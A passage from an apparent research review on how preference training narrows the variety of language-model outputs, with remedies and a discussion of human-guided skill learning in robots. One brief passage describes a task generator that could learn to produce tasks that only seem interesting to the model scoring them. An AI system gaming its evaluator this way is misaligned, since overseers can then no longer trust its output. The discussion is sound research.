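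π\*(y) = π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/τ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

If two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 1, the one with the higher reward becomes exp(1/τ) times as likely as the other.

| τ | Odds in favour of the better answer | Probability of the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 to 1 | over 99.99% |

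This narrowing happens even when the preferences contain no errors. In the Bradley–Terry model, if two answers differ in reward by 1, 73% of people choose the better one, and at τ = 1 the language model gives the two answers in that proportion. At τ = 0.1, the answer that 27% of people prefer appears about once in 22,000 replies. More feedback would not fix this, though it could correct a robot's low estimate of an area nobody has judged. The effect of τ depends on the scale of the reward, as does the effect of HaSD's preference weight.

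Researchers disagree about whether the penalty prevents *mode collapse*, or concentration on a few outputs. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum gives a nonzero probability to every answer the original model could give, and concludes that collapse cannot happen. But a nonzero probability can be as small as one in 22,000, so the model could still concentrate on a few outputs. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pressure toward collapse to the expected reward itself, which the penalty only counteracts.

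*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) adds that the optimum can heavily favour one answer even when the rewards are equal. If the original model gives one correct answer 99% of the time and another 1% of the time, and both earn the same reward, the penalty preserves that ratio at every value of τ.

### Summaries before and after preference training

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues made the first thorough comparison of the training stages. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, using about 64,000 comparisons from human annotators. For each of 500 posts, they drew 16 summaries from the fine-tuned model and 16 from the same model after RLHF.

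After RLHF, summaries of the same post differed much less from one another in wording and meaning. A third measure of variety, how often the summaries contradict one another, showed no meaningful change. GPT-4, used in place of human judges, also rated the summaries as better, even for news articles, a kind of text not used in training.

A larger penalty should keep the model closer to its more varied starting point, so Kirk and colleagues also tested whether it would preserve variety, using four weights from 0.01 to 1. Higher weights reduced the variety of the summaries and generally made them worse. This may be because the formula describes only the optimal policy and a real training run can end far from it, but the experiment did not establish the cause. A developer therefore can't rely on the penalty to control variety the way a user of α-HaSD can by adjusting α.

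The evidence covers only one kind of task. In initial tests on following instructions, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful differences in variety, but they suspected this was because their measures were suited to short texts.

### How much of the loss comes from preferences?

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied Olmo 3, a newer family of models whose developers released a copy after every training stage. They compared 13 copies on 15 tasks, with 16 answers per question. They used a network to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measured variety as the average distance between the lists.

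The "Think" models learn to write out their reasoning before answering, and the "Instruct" models answer directly. The "RL-Zero" models learn only from rewards for completing tasks, without imitation or preference pairs. The preference stage uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which optimises the penalised objective by training the model directly on pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over the tasks.

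| Models | Imitation | Preference pairs | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss happened before the models were trained on preferences. The Think models had already been trained to imitate about 2.3 million examples written by only two other models, and Karouzos and colleagues suggest that this left little variety for the preference stage to remove. The Instruct models learned from more sources and lost more variety at the preference stage. A GPT model, rather than people, judged some of their preference pairs, so even the 23% is not purely an effect of human preferences.

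Training a model to imitate data can increase its variety as well as reduce it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that some models start out less varied than the target data and others more varied, and that fine-tuning can bring both closer to the data's level of variety.

Part of the measured loss is also desirable. If a base model answers a sum correctly half the time and makes assorted mistakes otherwise, removing the mistakes makes its answers less varied without losing anything useful. Karouzos and colleagues separated out this effect by measuring variety again among correct answers only. Less than 10% of the loss remained in one set of programming problems, 57–64% in mathematics, and 83% in a test of following precise instructions.

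The loss of variety among correct answers matters when a user draws several answers and takes the most common one. On school mathematics problems, this method raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points and the Think model's by 0.4. The Think model was still far more accurate on a single attempt, at 93% against the base model's 56%.

Creative writing has no set of wrong answers to remove. Another language model judged the trained models' stories better than the base model's in over 97% of comparisons, but the trained models' stories were about 63% less varied in meaning. Their wording became more varied, so counting only different words would have missed the loss.

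### Raters' preference for typical text

Even when several answers are equally good, human ratings may favour one of them. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters tend to prefer familiar, predictable text. They describe the learned reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α·log π₀(y)

where r_true is the answer's real quality, π₀ is the probability the base model gives it, and α measures the strength of the bias towards typical text.

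To estimate α, they used a dataset of answers that people had rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of answers to the same question with equal correctness ratings, then checked whether the answer that was more probable under a base model was rated more helpful. More probable answers did receive higher helpfulness ratings, with α estimated at 0.57 ± 0.07 using one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 using another.

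Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

π\*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1+α/τ)·exp(r_true(y)/τ)

Any positive α makes common answers more common. Suppose two equally good answers start at 60% and 40%, and α is 0.5. At τ = 0.5, the exponent is 2 and the first answer rises to 69%. At τ = 0.1, the exponent is 6 and it rises to 92%. (The measured values of α do not fit directly into this calculation, because Zhang and colleagues used the average log-probability per token and the formula uses that of the whole answer.)

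The measurement shows that raters favour probable text, but they may have good reason to. One of two equally correct answers can be clearer, and clearer writing may also be more predictable. Part of α would then reflect quality. The effect on variety would be the same, but a developer would have less reason to remove it.

### Do different models give the same answers?

Switching from a repetitive model to another adds variety only if the two models give different answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, put 100 open-ended requests to 25 models, 50 times each. They scored the similarity of answers on a scale where unrelated texts get 0.1 to 0.2. For answers from the same model, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as alike, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82.

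Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to the same request share a topic and format, so they should score far higher than unrelated texts even if their ideas differ. They collected pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, and 20–32% of these pairs also scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. Neither study measured how alike people's answers would be, so it is hard to say how much of the similarity is specific to language models.

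The two groups also disagree about how varied models' answers are when asked for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues saw two main groups of answers, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. In Schaeffer and colleagues' sample of 750 answers from 15 models, 80.5% mentioned a river, and other comparisons included a pickpocket, a glacier and a candle. However, much of this variety came from answers that listed several metaphors. Among answers that gave only one, 85% used a river. Schaeffer and colleagues' results therefore correct the description of two clusters, but still show a strong concentration on one idea.

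*Artificial Hivemind* compares finished models, so it can't show whether preference training made them alike. Shared training text could also have done so. Jiang and colleagues also had 25 people judge each example, and found that reward models matched human ratings less well where people disagreed about answers of similar overall quality. A single reward function can represent such a disagreement only as a small difference in score, which a low τ then turns into a large difference in probability.

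### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues' remedy needs no training. The user asks for several responses with the probability of each, such as five jokes about coffee instead of one. They reason that a narrowed model gives the most typical response to any request, and that the typical response to a request for a distribution is a varied list. In creative writing, this produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as asking directly, and recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety. Quality fell when they asked for too many answers at once.

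The probabilities may not be necessary. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared this prompt with a plain request for all the answers to simple questions. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 93% of the possible answers with the plain request and 87% when it also had to give probabilities. For a smaller Llama model, the figures were 92% and 94%. This challenges Zhang and colleagues' explanation of why the prompt works, but not their measurement of raters' bias.

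Schaeffer and colleagues also found that prompting raised variety, while Karouzos and colleagues conclude that prompting or other changes after training cannot solve the problem alone. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by stopping the Think models from writing out their reasoning, which did not restore variety. They did not ask for lists, so their evidence is too narrow to rule out other prompts. However, prompting leaves the work to the user, and it can't recover an answer that the model no longer gives under any prompt.

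### Training on preferences for varied answers

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) changes which pairs of answers the model learns from. The program samples several answers to each request and divides them by a reward threshold. It marks the answer least like the others in the group above the threshold as preferred, and the answer most like the others in the group below as rejected. Training is otherwise ordinary DPO.

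Six metaphors for time might receive these scores, with the threshold at 0.6:

| Answer | Reward | Ordinary DPO pair | Diverse pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| River, well written | 0.9 | Preferred | |
| River, nearly as good | 0.8 | | |
| Pickpocket | 0.7 | | Preferred |
| River, flat | 0.5 | | Rejected |
| River, clumsy | 0.4 | | |
| Locksmith, muddled | 0.2 | Rejected | |

The diverse pair trains the model to favour the pickpocket over another river. However, the preferred answer scores 0.7 instead of 0.9, and the pair does nothing to discourage the muddled answer, the worst of the six. A higher threshold limits the drop in score but leaves fewer unusual answers to choose from. Like DOMiNO, the method selects for variety above a minimum level of performance, and it can promote only answers that the model has already produced.

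Another remedy changes the penalty. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a proposal by Slocum and colleagues to split it into two parts, using the identity

−KL(π‖π₀) = H(π) + E[log π₀(y)]

The entropy H(π) is larger when the model spreads its probability over many answers, and the second term is larger when it gives answers that were likely under the original model. If these terms have separate weights a and b, the optimal distribution is proportional to π₀(y)^(b/a)·exp(r(y)/a). Suppose two answers were equally likely under the original model and their rewards differ by 1. With both weights at 0.1, the answer with the higher reward gets over 99.99% of their combined probability. Raising a to 1 and leaving b at 0.1 lowers this to 73%.

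But the original model then does less to keep out bad text. Suppose that model was 1,000 times less likely to produce a garbled sentence than a normal one, and the reward model mistakenly gives both the same score. With equal weights, the garbled sentence stays 1,000 times less likely. With a at 1 and b at 0.1, the ratio falls to 1,000^0.1, or about 2, so the trained model would produce the garbled sentence about half as often as the normal one.

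Skipping the preference stage altogether reduces performance more. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all of the base model's variety in creative writing, but their stories won only about half of their comparisons with the base model's. They answered school mathematics problems correctly on 50–61% of single attempts, compared with 93% for Think.

### Different answers and different strategies

Karouzos and colleagues compared only final answers, so their figures do not show how many methods the models tried while learning. A model could solve an equation by the same method every time and describe it in different words, or reach one correct answer by several methods.

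*Rewarding the Rare* (2026) describes how reinforcement learning on reasoning problems can settle on a single standard solution for each problem. First-attempt success may rise while the benefit of further attempts stops growing. To counter this, the method uses another language model to sort attempts by strategy, then gives more weight to correct attempts that use a rare strategy. If six correct solutions use algebra and two use a diagram, weighting each by one over the size of its group makes a diagram solution count three times as much as an algebraic one. *Poly-EPO* (2026) also aims to encourage new strategies that have not yet earned a high reward.

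A general bonus for randomness does not reliably preserve variety. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that adding an entropy bonus with a fixed weight did not prevent the loss of exploration. Much of the work it covers rewards answers that a program can check, so a model can stop exploring even when its training uses no human preferences.

### Language models that act in an environment

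Some language models act in a game or another environment instead of writing a single answer. *APEX* (2026) tested two such agents in a maze of 25 cells. One wrote notes about its earlier attempts and used them in the next attempt, and the other had no memory. The agent with notes settled on a route to a reward of 40 and never found the cell worth 80, which the agent without memory sometimes reached. In most of the three text adventure games tested, the agent with notes had a higher average score but a lower best score.

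Both agents used the same language model, so the difference came from the notes, not from preference training. *DORA Explorer* (Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino, 2026) doesn't test preference training either, because it changes only how an agent selects its actions. Sampling tokens more randomly can turn "go north" into "walk north" without changing where the agent goes. The paper's method instead lists several complete actions, scores them by the model's own probabilities and samples among them. In one set of text games, it raised a small model's score from 31% to 46%.

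Training can also target strategies directly. In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026), the agent first writes down a strategy and then chooses actions that fit it, which helped it learn tasks that the original model failed even after many attempts. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026), which is closer to preference training, compares recorded attempts that branch from the same state and trains the agent to keep several successful branches instead of one. This training does not cover successful branches that are missing from the recordings.

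The formula for the optimum also applies to robots. CDP's exploration target is the case where τ = 1 and the original policy visits every state equally often, so its preference term alone steers the agent only weakly. At τ = 0.1, with rewards scaled from 0 to 1, the agent would visit the best state 22,026 times as often as the worst. However, CDP and HaSD also reward skills for differing from one another, while the standard objective for language models has no such term. The percentages of variety that language models lose are therefore a poor guide to how much variety a robot's skills would lose.

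## Whether an agent should learn only what its designers specified

Guidance can remove variety, but the loss matters only if someone would later have needed the missing behaviours. The worry that they would rests on three claims:

1. People can favour only behaviours whose value they recognise.
2. A guided agent learns only behaviours that people favour.
3. Some behaviours that the agent will need, for safety or for usefulness, are not among those people favour.

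If all these claims are true, the agent's repertoire will have gaps, most likely in situations its designers did not foresee. Each claim is partly true, and how far it holds depends on the form of guidance.

### Recognising a behaviour without having foreseen it

Hand-written safety rules cover only the dangers someone foresaw, and an engineer who picks example videos or describes a task in a prompt must likewise think of useful behaviours before training starts. Feedback during training removes much of this problem, because a person comparing clips can approve of a movement nobody had imagined. Hussonnois and colleagues expect people's preferences to develop as the agent shows them more varied skills.

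However, people can't always tell how valuable a behaviour is by watching it. Suppose a clip shows a robot lying on its back and rocking from side to side. The rocking might turn it over ten steps later, after the clip ends. A person would reasonably think almost any clip of a robot on its feet looks better, so the comparison would not capture the value of what the rocking makes possible.

In *OMNI*, a paper on choosing what an agent should practise next, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) are more optimistic about human judgement. They point out that children acquire skills through play and scientists explore new areas without knowing what will come of it. People can therefore sense that something is worth learning before they can say what it is for. This is plausible, but in preference-based training people usually judge which behaviour is better. Someone who answers honestly may reject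 a behaviour they would have called interesting.

### How far guidance confines an agent

CDP restricts an agent most closely to what people prefer, because its final skills all aim for places inside the preferred region. HaSD is looser, since a large enough diversity reward can outweigh people's dislike of a behaviour. A desirability score above zero also leaves some reward for moving through states that people rated as bad. An agent can still learn something new after it has finished learning its skills, if it has a reward for the new task and time to practise. This is little help in an emergency, when a robot has to act with the skills it already has.

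Guidance should be judged against what the agent would have learned without it. It cannot take away a behaviour that an unguided agent would never have found, and it sometimes adds one, as when preferences led HaSD's robots to push a box that the unguided method mostly left alone. Without human preferences, an agent would still be limited by its designers' choices, including which sensors it has and how its reward measures distance.

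### A robot that cannot get up

In a thought experiment, people teach a four-legged robot that every overturned posture is bad. The robot later trips on a kerb and lands on its back. This is a hard case because people were right that being overturned is bad, but the robot can get up only by moving through other overturned postures.

The robot can still learn to get up despite the bad rating, because getting up earns more reward than lying still. It only needs enough practice on the ground to discover how. Suppose the preference reward is −1 for each overturned step and 0 for each upright one, and the robot falls with 100 steps left in the episode. Its total preference reward over those steps is −100 if it lies still but only −20 if it rights itself in 20 steps. If the method instead multiplies the diversity reward by a score of 0 for overturned postures, lying still brings no penalty, but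 the robot earns nothing until it gets up.

Successful guidance reduces that practice. Suppose the robot falls in half of its episodes at first, but in only one in 500 once it has learned to stay upright. It will then have about 20 chances to practise getting up in the next 10,000 episodes. If the simulator ends each episode as soon as the robot falls, the robot will have no chances to practise.

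CDP could leave the same gap. Overturned states would fall below the region threshold, so every skill would aim for an upright state. In principle this also rewards a fallen robot for getting up. But if every training episode starts with the robot standing, and it rarely falls, the robot will get almost no practice starting from the ground.

An unguided agent might happen to be better at getting up than a guided one. Simulated robots trained with METRA often rolled and flipped, so they spent time on their backs and may sometimes have rolled back onto their feet. Researchers who tested guidance against flipping counted fewer flips as success, so a robot could score perfectly and still be unable to get up.

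This case is easy to fix. If the engineer starts one episode in ten with the robot on its back, 10,000 episodes will include 1,000 attempts at getting up, and people can still rate overturned postures poorly. The engineer has to think of falls first, but most would, because falls are an obvious accident for a walking robot. The concern is more serious for accidents that nobody has thought of, because nobody will arrange for the robot to practise recovering from them.

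There is some evidence that ratings made under normal conditions poorly predict which skills will be useful after a change. In SMERL's tests, the half-cheetah skill that scored worst in the original environment became the best of the five under a strong force on one joint. Discarding low-rated skills can therefore remove one that would be useful later, although the researchers chose the change themselves, and an existing skill could partly cope with it.

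### The case for learning only what people understand

SRSD learns only skills that humans find meaningful. Hussonnois and colleagues call this a key limitation, but a desirable one when the aim is aligned behaviour. They don't develop the argument further, though there are several good reasons to agree with them.

One argument for limiting an agent to specified behaviours is that most of the behaviours people would leave out are worthless. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent that could endlessly rearrange silverware into slightly new configurations. Every arrangement is new and learnable, but practising them takes time away from everything else. If the agent has a limited number of training steps, leaving out the silverware may increase the number of useful skills it learns.

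Another reason is that people need to understand a skill to supervise it. Suppose a robot has 1,000 skills and its owner can describe 50 of them. The owner can ask for those 50, test them and forbid them in particular rooms. Testing the other 950 in an empty room may not reveal what the robot would do beside a child. The cooking robot that learns to cut both bread and the cook's hand would be dangerous even if one of its stranger movements might someday be useful.

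Unguided learning may also fail to find the behaviour an emergency requires. An agent could learn a thousand extra ways of walking, none of which would help the robot on its back. Anyone who rejects guidance because it might exclude a vital skill therefore needs a reason to think the unguided agent would have learned that skill.

The case for restricting a robot to familiar behaviour is strongest where the robot can safely do nothing. A warehouse robot that falls over can wait for someone to pick it up, but one that falls while inspecting a remote pipeline may have to recover by itself. Waiting can be dangerous if a robot has fallen in a road.

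The argument also supports restricting an agent to what people can understand, which is broader than what they specified at the start. In SRSD, the number of relevant kinds of behaviour is fixed during training. Hussonnois and colleagues plan to let the relevant kinds change, which they say would better reflect skill discovery in the real world. People could then add "getting up" after seeing the robot do it, and the skill would still be meaningful to them.

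### When rewarding progress prevents it

An agent may also need to learn behaviours that seem useless before it can learn useful ones. The best-known version of this argument comes from evolutionary computation, in which a program makes random changes to a population of candidate solutions and normally keeps those that score best. Lehman and Stanley (2011) argue in *Abandoning Objectives* that scoring candidates by how close they are to a goal often fails to reward the *stepping stones*, the intermediate solutions that lead to it. They compare this to a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart. To escape, you first have to push them together, which seems to make things worse.

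In one of their experiments, a program evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze with misleading dead ends. Suppose a dead end lies 2 metres from the goal, on the wrong side of a wall, while the open route first leads 9 metres away. If the program scores each network by how close the robot ends up to the goal, networks that enter the dead end score higher than those that set off along the open route. The program keeps the higher-scoring networks and discards the others, so the population gets stuck.

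*Novelty search* ignores the goal and rewards networks that take the robot to parts of the maze earlier networks did not reach. Once many robots have ended up in the dead end, going there earns little reward, and the search spreads to other corridors. Lehman and Stanley found that novelty search reached the goal in significantly fewer attempts than the search that rewarded progress. In a second experiment, with simulated two-legged robots, it also produced controllers that walked significantly further.

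They do not claim that novelty search works for every problem. The maze was designed to be deceptive, so the result shows that rewarding progress can keep a search from reaching its goal, but not how often this happens. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues that the problem gets worse as goals become more ambitious, because a score for closeness to the goal then gives less information about which direction to search.

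### Do preferred regions mislead in the same way?

A preferred region differs from a goal because people rate its states by how much they like them, not by how close they are to a target. The maze result applies directly only to the last stage of CDP, where each skill receives more reward as it gets closer to the centre of its patch. In a building with walls, that reward could lead a robot into a dead end, as a similar reward did in the maze tests by Campos and colleagues.

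The stepping stones in novelty search are earlier networks that the program modifies to produce later ones, not places that a robot passes through. In skill discovery, the equivalent is a skill that makes another skill easier to learn. For example, deliberately rolling over might be a stepping stone to getting up. If people rate rolling at 0.3 and getting up at 0.9, a region threshold of 0.5 excludes rolling, and the agent may never learn to get up.

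Lehman and Stanley cite a controversial view in biology that strong selection can limit complexity by removing every departure from the best current behaviour. A high region threshold could have a similar effect. In half-cheetah tests, Hussonnois and colleagues found that speeds varied less between skills at a high threshold than at the intermediate value of 0.5. But speeds also varied less at a low threshold, and the tests did not measure whether learning one skill helped with another.

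Human choices can also find stepping stones. In one case, people evolved a picture of a skull by selecting pictures that didn't look like skulls but interested them for other reasons. When a program rewarded pictures for resembling the finished skull, the results were still poor after 30,000 generations. The people succeeded because they weren't judging the pictures by their resemblance to a skull. People who judge a robot's behaviour only by whether it looks like good walking are selecting more like the program.

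Searching for novelty also has problems, since someone has to decide what counts as new. Zhang and colleagues warn that an agent can satisfy a novelty measure with many trivial solutions that differ only superficially. Two of Zhang's co-authors, Lehman and Stanley, had earlier argued for searching without a goal, but they helped to develop this paper's method, which uses human judgements of interest to direct the search.

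### Asking a language model what is interesting

OMNI chooses tasks for an agent to practise that the agent can currently learn and that people would find interesting. To find learnable tasks, it tracks the agent's success rate on each one and favours those where the rate has recently changed. A language model then receives a list of tasks that the agent already does well and predicts which of the others people would find interesting. Zhang and colleagues reason that these models have learned human ideas of what is interesting from the large amount of text people have written.

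The program multiplies a boring task's chance of selection by 0.001. With 10 interesting tasks and 90 boring ones that are otherwise equal, the boring tasks would together receive about 0.9% of the practice. This is less final than a ban because the program rescales the chances to add up to 1, so boring tasks get a larger share if the agent stops making progress on the interesting ones.

Zhang and colleagues tested OMNI in Crafter, a two-dimensional game in which an agent collects materials and makes tools. They defined 15 tasks as interesting and added 90 boring ones that required doing the same thing several times, such as collecting several pieces of wood instead of one. They also added 1,023 tasks that the agent could never complete. The table shows the median number of tasks, over ten runs, that the agent learned to complete at least 20% of the time.

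| How the program chose tasks | Interesting tasks learned (of 15) | Interesting and boring tasks learned (of 105) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 4 |
| By learning progress | 9 | 55 |
| By learning progress and interest | 14 | 82 |

With guidance, the agent also learned more of the boring tasks, although the program rarely selected them. This is good evidence that guidance can widen what an agent learns. However, an agent that is good at collecting wood can also collect it several times. In two further versions of the test, the boring tasks were combinations of interesting ones or the same tasks under different names. The agent could therefore neglect the boring tasks without missing a separate kind of behaviour, whereas the robot on its back would miss one.

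The language model also performed almost as well as an oracle that knew which tasks the researchers counted as interesting. It had learned to match their judgements, but the test could not show whether it would identify valuable tasks they had overlooked.

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) removes the fixed list of tasks. A language model proposes a new task and writes the code for a simulated world and a reward. A check then compares the proposal with similar tasks in an archive and discards it if it is not interesting. The agent trains on the task, starting from the policy for the most similar task it has already learned. The archive keeps both successes and failures, so one task can become a stepping stone to another.

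The system started with three task descriptions that contained no moving objects, and later wrote tasks with moving platforms, levers and obstacles. In one run with real training, a simulated wheeled robot learned 16 tasks, failed 6 and skipped one that the system judged uninteresting. Faldor and colleagues also found that the full system produced significantly more varied tasks than a version that did not consider whether tasks were interesting. In that comparison, they assumed that the agent could solve every task and measured variety from the tasks' descriptions and code, so the result gives little evidence of how many different behaviours a robot would learn.

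These systems avoid part of the concern because a person doesn't have to anticipate each useful task, and a task can be interesting before anyone knows its purpose. A language model might well suggest that a robot practise getting up after a fall, because people have written a lot about falling, but it has less to draw on for behaviours nobody has described. Faldor and colleagues cannot rule out that their system's tasks resemble its training data, although they searched online and did not find the same tasks. They suggest that a growing archive of discoveries could lead the system beyond human data, but leave this to future research.

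Zhang and colleagues also expect any model of what is interesting to develop faults when a system optimises against it. For example, a task generator trained to score well on the model might learn to produce tasks that only seem interesting. They propose correcting the model with regular human feedback. That feedback would catch bad tasks that the system proposes, but people would still have few chances to correct the system's neglect of good ones, for the same reason that a preference model's underestimates can persist.

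### Missing behaviours, harmful behaviours and whose preferences count

Guidance can fail by leaving out good behaviour, by letting in bad behaviour or by reflecting only some people's preferences. Critics of guided learning may mean any of these, but fixing one can make another worse.

| Fault | Example | Effect of a more permissive standard |
|---|---|---|
| Good behaviour is missing | A robot never learns to get up | May help |
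| Bad behaviour gets in | A classifier approves of flipping on ground of a certain colour | Usually makes it worse |
| Only some people's preferences count | A robot enters bedrooms because its judges did not mind | Depends on who objects |

The argument about foresight is mainly about missing behaviour. Lowering a threshold could help with that, but it could admit the cook's injury as well as the robot's recovery. More accurate feedback could reduce both faults, because people would underrate fewer good behaviours and overrate fewer bad ones.

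Accurate feedback from the wrong group of people would not fix the remaining fault. Consulting more people might help, but the result depends on how the designer combines their answers. Suppose three people each approve of 60% of an agent's possible behaviours, and their opinions are independent. The agent keeps about 22% of the behaviours if all three people must approve, and about 94% if one person's approval is enough. In practice people's opinions overlap, so the difference would be smaller.

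The robot experiments provide little evidence on this problem. The researchers themselves were the judges in the human tests of HaSD and SRSD, and they knew the task and presumably wanted much the same thing.

### Learning widely and restricting use later

Designers can avoid choosing between a narrow agent and a dangerous one by letting the agent learn many behaviours and restricting which ones it uses. α-HaSD works somewhat like this. Because the agent practises with several preference weights, including zero, it learns skills that ignore preferences as well as skills that follow them. A user can keep the weight high for everyday work and lower it if the restricted skills prove inadequate.

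This worked in the circular room with hazards insofar as a weight of zero still produced skills that spread across the whole room. However, only about a fifth of training episodes used that weight. On a more complex body, the agent might need far more unrestricted practice to learn anything as difficult as getting up.

One objection is that the unwanted skills remain available. In the circular room, anyone who can set the weight to zero gets an agent that crosses the hazards. A developer could lock the weight, but then the user could not lower it in an emergency. Deleting the skills would protect better against misuse, but would make the agent as narrow as one that never learned them.

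Negative weights are worse because they reward behaviour that people dislike. If each step on broken glass has a preference reward of −1, a weight of −0.2 gives the robot a reward of 0.2 for every such step. A user probably could not cause this by lowering a finished agent's weight, because α-HaSD failed at weights outside its training range. But someone who could retrain the agent with a negative weight would already have a preference model that identifies what people dislike. Hussonnois and colleagues recommend always keeping the weight positive. Taken literally, this would also exclude a weight of zero, which preserves the most variety.

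Restricting which learned skills an agent may use also does not prevent harm during practice, such as when a real cooking robot first experiments with a knife. A designer could reduce this risk by setting strict limits to prevent severe harm from the start, such as a maximum contact force, and using preferences only to choose among the remaining skills. The designer would still have to foresee the severe harms, but listing these may be easier than listing every useful behaviour.

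Finally, the agent needs a way to decide when to use a skill that people normally dislike. For the robot on its back, an engineer could write a rule that selects the skill for getting up whenever the body is upside down. Without such a rule, the robot would have to try its skills one after another until something worked. With five skills, as in SMERL's tests, this takes little time. With thousands of skills and a limited battery, the robot might fail to find the right skill even though it has learned it.
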